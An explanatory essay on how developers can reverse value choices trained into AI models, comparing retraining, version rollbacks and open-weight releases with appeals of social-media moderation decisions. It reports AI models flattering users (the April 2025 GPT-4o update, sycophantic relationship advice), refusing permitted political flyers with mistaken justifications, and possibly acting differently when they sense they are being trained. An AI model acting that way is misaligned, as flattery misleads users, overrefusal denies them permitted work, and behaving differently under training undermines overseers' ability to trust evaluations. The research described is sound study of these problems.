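# Reversing value choices in AI models: retraining, model versions and open-weight releases

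## What a value choice in a model is, and what reversing it means

A value choice is a developer's decision about how a model should treat a contested matter. One example is how readily an AI assistant agrees with its user, which its developer decides on purpose or by accident. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a partner and asks whether the partner was in the wrong. The assistant can say yes, which is pleasant to hear, or point out that it has heard only one side. The facts do not settle which answer is better, because the assistant does not have them, and people differ on how much comfort and how much frankness they want from a machine. The model will still lean one way across a very large number of conversations because of how a company trained it. Other value choices include which requests a model refuses and whose instructions it follows when instructions conflict.

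Developers sometimes want to reverse a value choice, or come under pressure to. The steps required depend on how the choice got into the model and who has copies of the model by then.

Measuring sycophancy, the tendency to agree too much, requires first deciding what counts as sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's assistant, what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. A company that cared more about warmth would have defined sycophancy differently and counted fewer cases, so the percentage depends on a value judgement. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced the same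 difficulty in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rule against lying can conflict with the rule to be warm, and that the company settles the conflict by asking for politeness while ruling out white lies that amount to sycophancy.

### How training produces the behaviour

A language model turns an input, such as the message about the quarrel, into an output that depends on a long series of numbers, the model's weights. A training program sets these weights. It gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the target, shifts the weights slightly to make the target more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision.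 The weights contain no line of text about agreeing with users.

A language model is first trained to predict text. At this stage it can continue a flattering letter as well as a scathing review, and it has no settled manner towards users because it is not yet an assistant. That manner comes mostly from post-training, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. If the examples on relationship trouble all mention that there may be another side to the story, the model will tend to mention it too. In preference optimization, the developer supplies comparisons or scores that favour some answers over others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the target of fine-tuning as a curated answer and the target of preference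 optimization as a ranking of possible behaviours. Preference optimization normally also keeps the model close to a reference version, so that it still produces plausible language as its habits change. The two stages need not contribute equally. In the experiments of *Value Drifts* (2025), fine-tuning set a model's stances and common preference datasets barely changed them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works in practice. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, is safe, fits the Model Spec and pleases users, and the company decides how much each one counts. Much of the value choice is made in setting those weights. OpenAI acknowledges that users' thumbs-up ratings can favour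 agreeable answers, so a developer that gives those ratings more weight may end up with a more agreeable model without anyone there deciding that agreement was good.

Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice. It studied how people press Claude in these conversations, for instance by criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and built artificial training scenarios from those patterns. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. To test the new version, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions its rate of sycophancy was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell on subjects that the new training data had not targeted. Anthropic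 makes no causal claim, since many things change between versions. If the new data did cause these drops, training on one topic changed behaviour on several others, which is roughly what one would expect if the model doesn't handle relationship advice separately from other subjects.

Whoever runs a model can also change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message, without retraining it.

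### Why there is nothing to delete

A moderator can find and remove a post, but a model's readiness to agree isn't stored as a separate record that a developer can delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) examines proposed methods for making a model "forget". It starts from the premise that nobody can cleanly identify a specific piece of information in a trained model's weights and delete it. A developer can take items out of the training data and train a new model, but this is expensive and works only for discrete items, such as a particular image or scientific paper, not for a pattern that the model has picked up across many texts.

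Readiness to agree is a pattern of this kind. Any number of polite letters and encouraging replies may each have contributed a little to it. Taking out the most fawning of them would guarantee nothing about the model's later answers, because models generalise beyond what was in the data. (Bogen and colleagues make the point with Spiderman: a developer can remove every copyrighted image of him from the training set and still get a model that draws something very like him.)

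This can be overstated. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for where agreement arises in three fairly small open models, with seven to nine billion weights each. They used factual questions that a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after the user stated a wrong answer. They copied internal signals, one component at a time, from the run without the user's answer into the run with it, and checked which ones restored the correct answer. In the Llama model, a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information from one position in the text to another, carried the user's opinion towards the answer. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on plain questions very little.

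So researchers can find some structure, and perhaps one day modify it. But in the other two models a broader set of heads shared the signal. When the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?") without naming an answer, only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as when the user named one. Chen and colleagues also tested factual questions, whereas the quarrel with the partner has no agreed correct answer. They leave open whether the same heads carry a user's preferences in longer, open-ended conversations. If they do, switching them off might also make the model worse at heeding wishes it ought to heed.

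People who complain about sycophancy also object to more than agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user correspond to separate directions in a model's internal activity. They could turn each one up or down with little effect on the others. A developer that suppresses false agreement may therefore leave all of the flattery in place, even though its written rule covers both in a single entry.

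### Three things that "reversal" can mean

Someone who asks a developer to reverse a value choice may want the developer to adopt a different rule from now on, restore the earlier behaviour, or repair the damage the behaviour has already done. A developer can succeed at any one of these and still fail at the others.

To revise a rule for the future, the developer rewrites the document that describes how its models should behave and commits to training towards the new version. This does not change a model that is already running. OpenAI writes that it usually aims the Model Spec at behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models can depart from the document because training lags behind the text, accidentally teaches behaviour that contradicts it, or generalises in ways nobody intended. A model can also behave badly when the rule is already good. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o,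 a model then in use in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the rule did not need reversing.

A developer can restore the earlier behaviour for users in two ways. In a rollback, it returns users to an earlier version that still exists. In a forward correction, it trains and releases a new version in which the contested behaviour is different. A rollback brings back the whole old version, including its other faults, and does not change the training recipe. If the developer keeps giving users' ratings the same influence in training, the next version may well show the contested behaviour again.

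A rollback also needs an earlier version worth going back to. For Claude's relationship advice there may have been none, since Anthropic drew its test conversations from cases in which previous generations of the model had already been sycophantic. The company was aiming at behaviour that Claude had perhaps never shown. The word "reversal" fits this only loosely, although critics who ask for a value choice to be reversed would probably accept the result.

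Undoing the effects is the hardest of these and mostly has to happen outside the model. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophantic advice is agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow, with no plan, "sounds like the right call". Someone who quit on that advice in March is still without the job after the developer corrects the model in April. The developer generally does not know who such people are, because chat transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards or whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. Effects can also persist in other models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model with a learned value preference was used to train a smaller model, the smaller one acquired the preference even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Correcting the larger model afterwards would not change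 the smaller one.

A developer could also fail in the opposite way, by making amends to the people it misled without changing the rule or the model.

### Who can change what

Whether any of this is feasible depends heavily on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts for, and users can exchange text with it but can't access its weights. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

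When a hosted model has one current version, as in a chat application where everyone uses the same model, only the developer can retrain or replace it. The developer can do so for everyone at once and, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, without notice. It can also block a user altogether. If the developer makes the assistant less agreeable, users who preferred the old manner cannot keep it. They can only ask for gentler or blunter answers within a conversation, which OpenAI's rules, for example, treat as a legitimate request within safety limits.

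Businesses often reach a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send messages to the model. A developer may offer these customers several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that can remain available after newer ones are released. Suppose an advice app uses a March snapshot and the developer releases a less sycophantic one in April. The app's users keep getting the March behaviour until the app's maker switches or the developer withdraws the old snapshot. Each customer chooses among the snapshots the developer keeps available, so the corrected and uncorrected versions can be in use at the same time. This arrangement may make it easier to restore earlier behaviour, because a customer that dislikes an update can stay on the previous snapshot, or go back to it, without waiting for the developer to agree that anything is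 wrong.

Once a developer has published the weights, it loses most of these powers. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, states that such a developer can neither rescind access nor moderate how people use the model. A distribution platform such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Anyone who holds a copy can fine-tune it towards more or less agreement, or keep running the original indefinitely. Solaiman and colleagues count stable access and an unchanging version among the benefits of a local copy. The developer can still revise its rule and publish corrected weights, but it cannot make anyone switch from the old ones.

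The contrast is weaker for large models. Running Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight specialised processors, which Solaiman and colleagues estimate cost $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Many users of a model that size will therefore rely on a hosting company, which can choose the version, replace it and cut people off, just as a developer can with a model it hosts. If a model is small enough to run on a personal computer, the computer's owner has those powers.

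## How a decision about one post is reversed, and how a model differs

Social media companies have years of practice at reversing decisions about single posts. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed a picture from the site by a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes, although the photographer had blurred both nipples in line with the company's rules. The photographer took the case to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, in December 2025. Its reviewers disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the picture for users over 18. Meta did so in March 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

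### The steps under the Digital Services Act

The photographer had this route because of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which regulates online services. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post must send the author a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the law or platform rule behind the removal, disclose any use of automation and explain how to contest the decision. The author therefore knows which post was removed and what reasons to respond to.

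Article 20 gives the author at least six months from that notice to complain to the platform itself, free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", and it may not leave the outcome to software alone. If the complaint shows that the post broke neither the law nor the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, though the article sets no deadline in days.

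Nearly all reversals happen at this stage. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions about content or accounts through platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. This rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so it is not the error rate of moderation in general. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a later, unofficial count, gives a higher rate. It adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds 17.7 million full or partial reversals among 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39%. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate that total.

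Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The Centre asks the platform for the removed post, and the Centre's staff compare it with the platform's policies, with reference to human rights. If the platform hasn't sent the post within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without seeing it. The law allows up to 90 days for a decision in normal cases, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025).

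The defaults make the Centre's results awkward to read. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it issued more than 10,200 decisions, after 65 days on average, and 72% of them were defaults. Users won nearly nine in ten if one counts the defaults, and 59% if one counts only the cases in which the Centre saw the content. For removed posts alone, the Centre overturned the platform in 52% of the nearly 600 cases it could review. (The Commission also gives a figure of 52%, but for closed cases of every kind about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, at all the out-of-court bodies, in the first half of 2025. The match is a coincidence.)

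Winning doesn't guarantee that the post is restored, because these decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that by the end of August 2025 Meta had carried out about half of the Centre's rulings against it that it had responded to, around 100 cases. The Centre says it still gets no consistent data on whether its rulings are carried out. The 65 days therefore cover only the wait for a ruling, and the post may be restored later than that or not at all.

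### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has also set up and funds the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review the company's decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users must exhaust Meta's internal appeals before they can appeal to the Board, which chooses the cases it hears. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) describes the Board's rulings on individual cases as binding, unless carrying one out could violate the law. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

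The Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, about one for every 7,500 appeals, Social Media Today reported. It looks for cases whose lessons apply beyond one post. The Board also depends on Meta, the company it judges, for its existence. Meta considered dropping the Board before committing $13 million to keep it going through at least 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*.

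One Oversight Board case concerned a Brazilian Instagram post with a series of pictures celebrating older lesbian couples. One picture contained the word "sapatão", historically a slur against lesbians in Brazil and now also a term of pride. Meta removed the post as hate speech, and the user appealed. Meta restored it once the Board had selected the case, before any ruling, according to The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*. This happens often enough that the Board has a separate type of decision, the summary decision, for analysing removals that Meta has already reversed, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

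The Board still overturned the original removal. Meta's rules allow people to use a slur about themselves in a positive way. The reviewers had objected to a single picture without considering the whole series, and that picture didn't even contain the slur. The Board called these repeated errors. Restoring the post fixed the mistake for its author, but the same reviewers would judge the next person who used the word with pride.

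### What a restored post does not get back

A post can be restored too late to be useful, for example if it gives the meeting point for a protest that has already taken place. In October 2026 Meta removed accounts of the "No Kings" movement, which opposes policies of President Trump, on a weekend when the movement had scheduled nationwide protests. Meta apologised, restored service and blamed an automated system that had reacted to a spike in what a spokesman called the account's "reading" behaviour. In The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board asks why the company's election safeguards did not resolve the problem much faster.

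The post may also return with less reach than it had. Meta took down two videos about sexual harassment on public transport, one from India and one from Brazil, which their publishers had posted to raise awareness. After the Board stepped in, Meta put them back behind a warning screen and an age limit. It also made them non-recommendable, so people with the link could see that the videos were back, but Meta's systems would not suggest them to new viewers. According to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*, the Board objected to this last step because campaigners use the platforms to reach people who don't already follow them.

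Account suspensions are more serious, since owners may lose contacts and income while they wait. They are also harder to appeal, because a decision about a post is easy to reverse only if someone can find the post. In the vast majority of disputes over suspensions, Appeals Centre Europe never received the post that had supposedly broken the rules, and platforms sometimes replied that they could not locate it.

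### The same steps applied to a model

If a user asks an AI model for a flyer criticising a head of state and the model refuses, the user gets no statement of reasons in the sense of Article 17. The model may offer a reason, but it generates it the same way as any other text, and the reason may be wrong.

The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, also examined language models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers asked ten commercial models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to write flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders around the world. They sent the requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined to write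 a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarch, which did not apply to the user. Other models claimed to have a general policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles III.

The Board could not determine the cause of the gap, which might be the training text, post-training, deliberate restrictions or several of these together. The Board also used few prompts and drew no firm conclusion about any particular version. But the pattern became visible only because somebody sent the same requests about many countries and counted the refusals. A user who asks once about Thailand sees one refusal with a plausible excuse, and has no reason to suspect that the model would have answered the same request about Britain.

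| | A wrongly removed post | A value trained into a model |
|---|---|---|
| What is changed | Whether one stored item is visible | Weights that also shape the model's other answers, or the version that users reach |
| Who can identify it | The author, from the platform's notice | Usually only someone who compares many answers |
| How many people it affects | The author and those who would have seen the post | Everyone who uses the model or a product built on it |
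| Cost | A reviewer's time and a share of the appeals system | A round of training and testing, unless a suitable earlier version exists |
| Time | 65 days on average for a ruling at Appeals Centre Europe; no fixed limit for internal complaints | Short for a rollback, longer if the developer has to retrain, test and release |
| How success is checked | Look whether the post is back and whether the platform recommends it | Compare large samples of answers from before and after, on this subject and on others |

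A platform that restores the photographer's picture helps one photographer, and it would have to repeat the procedure for each of the others. A developer that manages to correct a hosted model corrects it for all users at once, including those who never noticed a problem. But some of those users preferred the old behaviour, whereas hardly anyone is worse off because one blurred photograph has returned to Facebook. Restoring the photograph also leaves every other post unchanged, while retraining may alter a model's other answers.

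### Rules and classifiers as the closer counterpart

This table is somewhat unfair because it compares a removed post with a trained value. A removal is a single output of a moderation system, so it corresponds to a single bad answer from a model, which the user can deal with by asking again, without any retraining. A trained value corresponds to the platform's rule on nudity or slurs, or to the classifier that enforces the rule, and those are much harder to reverse than a removal.

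The Commission's figures support the objection. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, rather than to act on reports of illegal content. Nearly every removal therefore follows from a company's earlier choice about what it wants on its service, which is effectively a value choice. The photographer's appeal did not change that choice, because the Centre only considered whether Meta had followed it.

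To change a rule, a platform has to rewrite the public text, then the internal guidance that tells moderators how to apply it, then retrain the moderators and adjust the software. These may not match. In the two harassment cases, the Board found gaps between Meta's public policies and its internal guidance, which appeared to require moderators to remove certain depictions of public masturbation even when the person posting meant to condemn them. If Meta had edited only the public rule, moderators would have kept deleting the same videos. OpenAI's models similarly lag behind its Model Spec.

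How quickly a policy changes also depends largely on whether the company wants the change. Meta revised its hateful conduct policy in January 2025, and Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* quotes the Board's objection to the speed. The Board asked Meta to assess how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people and to report on this every six months. Changes that outsiders ask for take longer. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta listed 6 of the Board's policy recommendations as complete, 34 as in progress and 3 as long term.

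A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Engineers train it on posts that human reviewers have labelled, then choose a threshold. If it scores posts from 0 to 1 and the platform removes everything above 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.9 spares some harmless posts but lets some harmful ones through. This change requires no training. But if the classifier can't distinguish "sapatão" used as an insult from "sapatão" used as a term of pride, it gives both a high score, and no threshold separates them. The engineers have to collect labelled examples of each use, retrain the classifier, compare it with the old one on posts that neither was trained on, and set the threshold again.

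This looks a lot like post-training in that there is no entry to delete, the change affects everyone on the platform, and the only way to check it is to count. Counting is no easier here than for sycophancy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content runs to hundreds of billions of pieces, so wrongful removals could number in the hundreds of millions. Meta also reports that nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and attributes this to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work, which altered the labels on the samples it measures. A company that had changed its nudity rule that quarter would have struggled to measure the effect.

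The objection can extend to ranking systems, which pick the posts a platform shows and their order. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes this kind of design as often more consequential than platforms' explicit rules, and distinguishes it from their role as judges of appeals. A ranking system trained on what users click closely resembles an assistant trained on what users rate highly, and if either turns out to favour the wrong thing, there is no single decision to overturn.

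The objection is largely right, and anyone who contrasts restoring a post with changing a model should acknowledge that they have picked the easiest decision for a platform to reverse. Some differences remain, though, when a model is compared with platform decisions that are harder to reverse.

A platform has a list of the posts its moderation classifier removed. If the classifier was wrong, the platform can run the corrected version over those posts, restore the ones it now passes and tell their authors. When a model wrongly declines to write a flyer, there is no flyer to restore. The user can ask again after the model is corrected, but only if they learn about the correction. Advice that was too agreeable is even harder to reverse, because the user may already have acted on it.

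A classifier is also a separate part. Meta can switch off the one for nudity and the rest of Instagram keeps running. It can also give certain accounts extra review before it acts against them, under a programme called cross-check, which the Board thinks would probably have prevented the "No Kings" removals. A generative model has no such switch for a tendency in its weights, since the same weights also translate letters and write code. (The attention heads that Chen and colleagues switched off are a partial exception.)

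However, some of what users take for a model's values lies outside its weights. The Board lists system-level instructions and automatic guardrails among the layers at which companies shape what a model produces. If a filter around the model blocked the flyer about the Thai king, the developer could remove the filter much as Meta would adjust a classifier, and the objection would hold in full. If the refusal came from post-training, the developer would have to retrain the model. The user sees the same words in either case, so anyone who demands a reversal can't tell whether it would take an afternoon or require a new version of the model.

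Another difference is institutional, and AI companies could narrow it. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, an Oversight Board member writing in her own name, found no mention of appeals or remedies in the "constitution" that Anthropic published for Claude, and no independent review of the company's basic choices. She asks for notice, explanations and ways to contest refusals, roughly what Articles 17, 20 and 21 give the author of a post. Such a procedure would help people discover patterns of error, which is the part that individual users of a model do worst, but it would help less with correcting them. When Meta loses an appeal, it restores the post and the case is over. An AI company that lost an appeal over the flyer could supply the flyer, but to prevent the next wrongful refusal it would have to change the model or something around it, which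 would also change answers for people who had no part in the dispute.

Nossel also warns that once Claude is "in the wild", adding the missing constraints will become virtually impossible. That seems too strong for a hosted model, since Anthropic can replace the version its customers reach. The warning fits open-weight models much better, because published weights keep working wherever somebody has kept a copy. Here the comparison with platforms fails even for rules and classifiers. Meta may be slow to change its nudity classifier, but the classifier works only where Meta runs it, so the old one stops removing photographs when Meta replaces it.

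## How further training changes a model's values

If a developer decides that its assistant should agree less readily with users, someone has to turn that decision into example answers, or comparisons between answers, before training can change the model's weights. At either step, the result can differ from what the developer intended.

### From a written rule to a changed answer

For supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write the example answers. A good answer about the quarrel with the partner might express sympathy and then ask how the partner would describe it. But "less readily" doesn't specify how much less, and a writer who takes the rule too literally will side with the partner every time. The model may then learn to contradict people. Writers also cover only the situations they think of. If all the examples concern romance, the model may not become equally frank about business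 plans.

The new examples then usually join a larger body of training data that other people compiled for other purposes. One example is Alpaca, a popular set of machine-written instructions and answers meant to teach a model to follow instructions. *Value Drifts* sampled Alpaca's answers on contested topics and classed 67% of them as supportive. The paper connects this to earlier findings that such synthetic data lean towards agreeable answers. Supporting a policy isn't the same as agreeing with a user, but a few hundred frank examples could easily have little effect among thousands of agreeable ones.

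The training program now changes the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, it does this to minimise −log π(y|x), where x is the user's message, y is the example answer and π(y|x) is the probability the model gives that answer. This makes the whole answer more likely, including its length, tone and use of bullet points, because nothing in the formula singles out the frank sentence.

Further training makes some answers more probable and others less, so the assistant may still flatter one user in twenty. To measure this, the developer has to sample many answers and count the flattering ones. The test questions may also be less challenging than real conversations, in which people argue back. And a model may behave differently when the context suggests it is being trained, so good results during training may not continue in ordinary use.

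### Which training data move a model's values

*Value Drifts* tracked this process from the training data to the models' answers. The researchers started with four models that had not been post-trained, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, each with three to eight billion weights. They fine-tuned these models on Alpaca or on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and saved copies during training.

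The researchers asked each copy 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 questions on each of 11 topics. Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and the researchers used the average of these probabilities as the copy's value on that topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. They measured how far each average moved during training, and what share of the training steps had passed before it came close to its highest or lowest point.

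Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' average scores substantially and early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral score by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised its neutral score by only 0.01 but its support score by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances in their training data. About 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral, probably because they came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides. A developer who chooses one of these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions is therefore also making a value choice, perhaps without knowing it.

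The researchers next applied preference optimization, using two common datasets and three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that this stage changes values little or not at all. That is fair for abortion, where no average moved by more than 0.13 after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets. But on climate change, training on the same dataset raised support by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than training on Alpaca changed the Llama model's support for immigration. It would be safer to conclude that preference optimization seldom reverses a model's values than that it barely changes them.

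Preference optimization may have had little effect because the algorithms are weak or because the data contain little to learn from. The researchers found that the preferred and rejected answers in the common datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone and style. So they had another model write 9,453 new pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained models to prefer either the supporting or the opposing answers.

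With these pairs, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53. When the researchers reversed the labels so that opposition was the preferred stance, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but not far enough to make it the main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO barely changed it in either direction, because the version the researchers used penalises any move away from the fine-tuned model. A smaller penalty allowed larger changes. The same preference data can therefore produce quite different values, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

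### Why the gap between paired answers matters

The formula that DPO minimises shows why the difference in stance, which the researchers call the value gap, has this effect:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. π is the model being trained, and π_ref is the same model before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scale the developer chooses. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was at the start.

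If both answers in a pair tell the user that their partner was wrong, but the preferred one has tidier paragraphs, the pressures to increase and reduce agreement largely cancel, and the model learns to write tidier paragraphs. If one answer agrees at once and the other asks for the partner's side, training changes how readily the model agrees. A developer that wants less agreement therefore needs pairs that differ in how readily they agree and in as little else as possible. If the frank answers are also shorter, the model may learn to be brief while remaining just as flattering.

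In April 2025, an update that trained GPT-4o on rated answers made it much more sycophantic. This fits the experiments if users' ratings favoured agreeable answers, because the higher-rated and lower-rated answers would then have differed widely in sycophancy.

The experiments used small models and tested their opinions on public issues, so they don't establish that readiness to agree works the same way. Some support comes from a much larger system, Google's Gemini. *Value Drifts* cites a 2026 AI Alignment Forum post by Engels and colleagues reporting that supervised fine-tuning also drives Gemini's safety behaviour.

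### Changing one value and keeping the rest

A developer that corrects an assistant already in use wants to keep nearly everything else about it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of ways to update language models repeatedly, express this as a quantity to minimise. In simplified notation it is:

$$F_t+\lambda D_t-\gamma S_t$$

The letter t is the current round of training. The first term, F, measures how badly the model fits the new preferences, in this case that it should agree less readily. The second, D, measures how far its behaviour has moved from that of earlier versions the developer approved, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The optional last term, S, gives credit for using a stored record of past preferences, and γ sets the size of the credit.

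With λ at zero, the developer may get an assistant that is franker but no longer refuses the requests it should. The assistant hardly changes if λ is very large. Developers find a setting in between mostly by trial and measurement.

A reversal raises another problem that no setting of λ solves. The old version's readiness to agree is part of the earlier behaviour, so the second term penalises the change that the first term rewards. The developer has to decide which parts of the old behaviour are still approved and leave the rest out of the comparison. The survey distinguishes forgetting an old norm from a conflict between two norms, and finds that most existing methods deal only with forgetting. Reversing a value choice is a case of conflict. The survey also found no dedicated benchmark for such conflicts, so a developer has little published evidence on which method would work best.

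Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, show how much a method against forgetting can achieve. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on six datasets in turn, covering instruction-following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. With ordinary sequential training, an AI judge's scores on the earlier tasks fell by 9.2 points on average by the end. With their method the scores rose by 1.3. (On a Mistral model they fell by 1.7, so the protection isn't complete.)

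Their method reduces the influence of preference pairs the model already gets right and mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into each new round of training. It also splits each weight change into a part that overlaps with earlier changes and a part that doesn't. In the main experiments, the researchers halved the overlapping part and kept the rest unchanged.

This method works well when the tasks are compatible, as these mostly were, but it could get in the way of a reversal. A correction that was the exact opposite of an earlier change would overlap with it completely, so the method would apply only half of the correction. The stored examples could also include the flattering answers that the developer now regrets. The developer could remove those examples and exempt the correction from the halving, but it would first have to know which examples and changes had taught the model to agree.

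### Trying the cheapest change first

Retraining may not be necessary to reverse a value choice. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks interventions by cost. Changing the prompt is cheapest, followed by having the model reason step by step before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization cost more. Continued pre-training, which extends the model's initial training with large amounts of selected text, is the most expensive.

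The researchers measured values with 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and converted the answers into scores on ten values such as power, tradition and benevolence. For each value, they recommend the intervention that needs the fewest resources to move the model far enough. They based that threshold on how much countries' populations differ from one another.

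They applied this to all ten values in two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B. According to their summary, a prompt was enough in 12 of the 20 cases and step-by-step reasoning in two, while five needed fine-tuning or preference optimization. They classify the remaining case, tradition in the Qwen model, as "completely immune to partial fine-tuning" and believe only continued pre-training can change it.

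The evidence does not support so strong a claim. Fine-tuning did move the Qwen model's score on tradition by 0.227, more than the prompt did, but the shift fell short of the threshold. Judging by which other results passed, that threshold was between 0.240 and 0.263. However, when the researchers checked their recommendations on a second dataset, they counted a shift of 0.215 as sufficient, and fine-tuning would have passed by that standard. Their procedure also puts a value in the top category when every less intensive method has failed, so the label is not evidence that continued pre-training would succeed.

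The check casts doubt on some other recommendations. The recommended intervention was the least demanding one that sufficed in 14 of the 20 cases, including all 12 in which the researchers had recommended a prompt. But four of the five values that the researchers had said needed training moved far enough with a prompt alone. Even in the original results, the researchers list power in the Qwen model as needing training but elsewhere describe a prompt that raised it from 0.44 to 0.85.

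The study gives fairly good evidence that prompts can shift a model's answers to survey questions, but weak evidence that some values resist fine-tuning. Its ranking also reflects the resources an intervention needs, not the size of its effect. For universalism, roughly concern for all people and for nature, a prompt moved the Qwen model by 0.296, while preference optimization moved it by only 0.071. Supervised fine-tuning had a larger reported effect than preference optimization in 19 of the 20 cases, which fits the results of *Value Drifts*.

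For a hosted assistant, this suggests trying the system prompt first. However, a prompt changes answers only while it is in place. It leaves the weights, and any leaning they produce, unchanged, and anyone who can edit the prompt can undo the correction.

### Whether models slip back

Further training can also undo a correction made by earlier training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to move them back towards the patterns of their initial training text.

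In their theoretical argument, the researchers treat a model as a way of compressing data. The better it predicts a text, the less space the text takes up. A little training on something new makes the model worse at compressing everything it learned before, and the loss for each earlier dataset is roughly inversely proportional to its size. If the initial text is 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, the model's fit to the post-training data deteriorates about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the initial text. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the researchers acknowledge is its main weakness.

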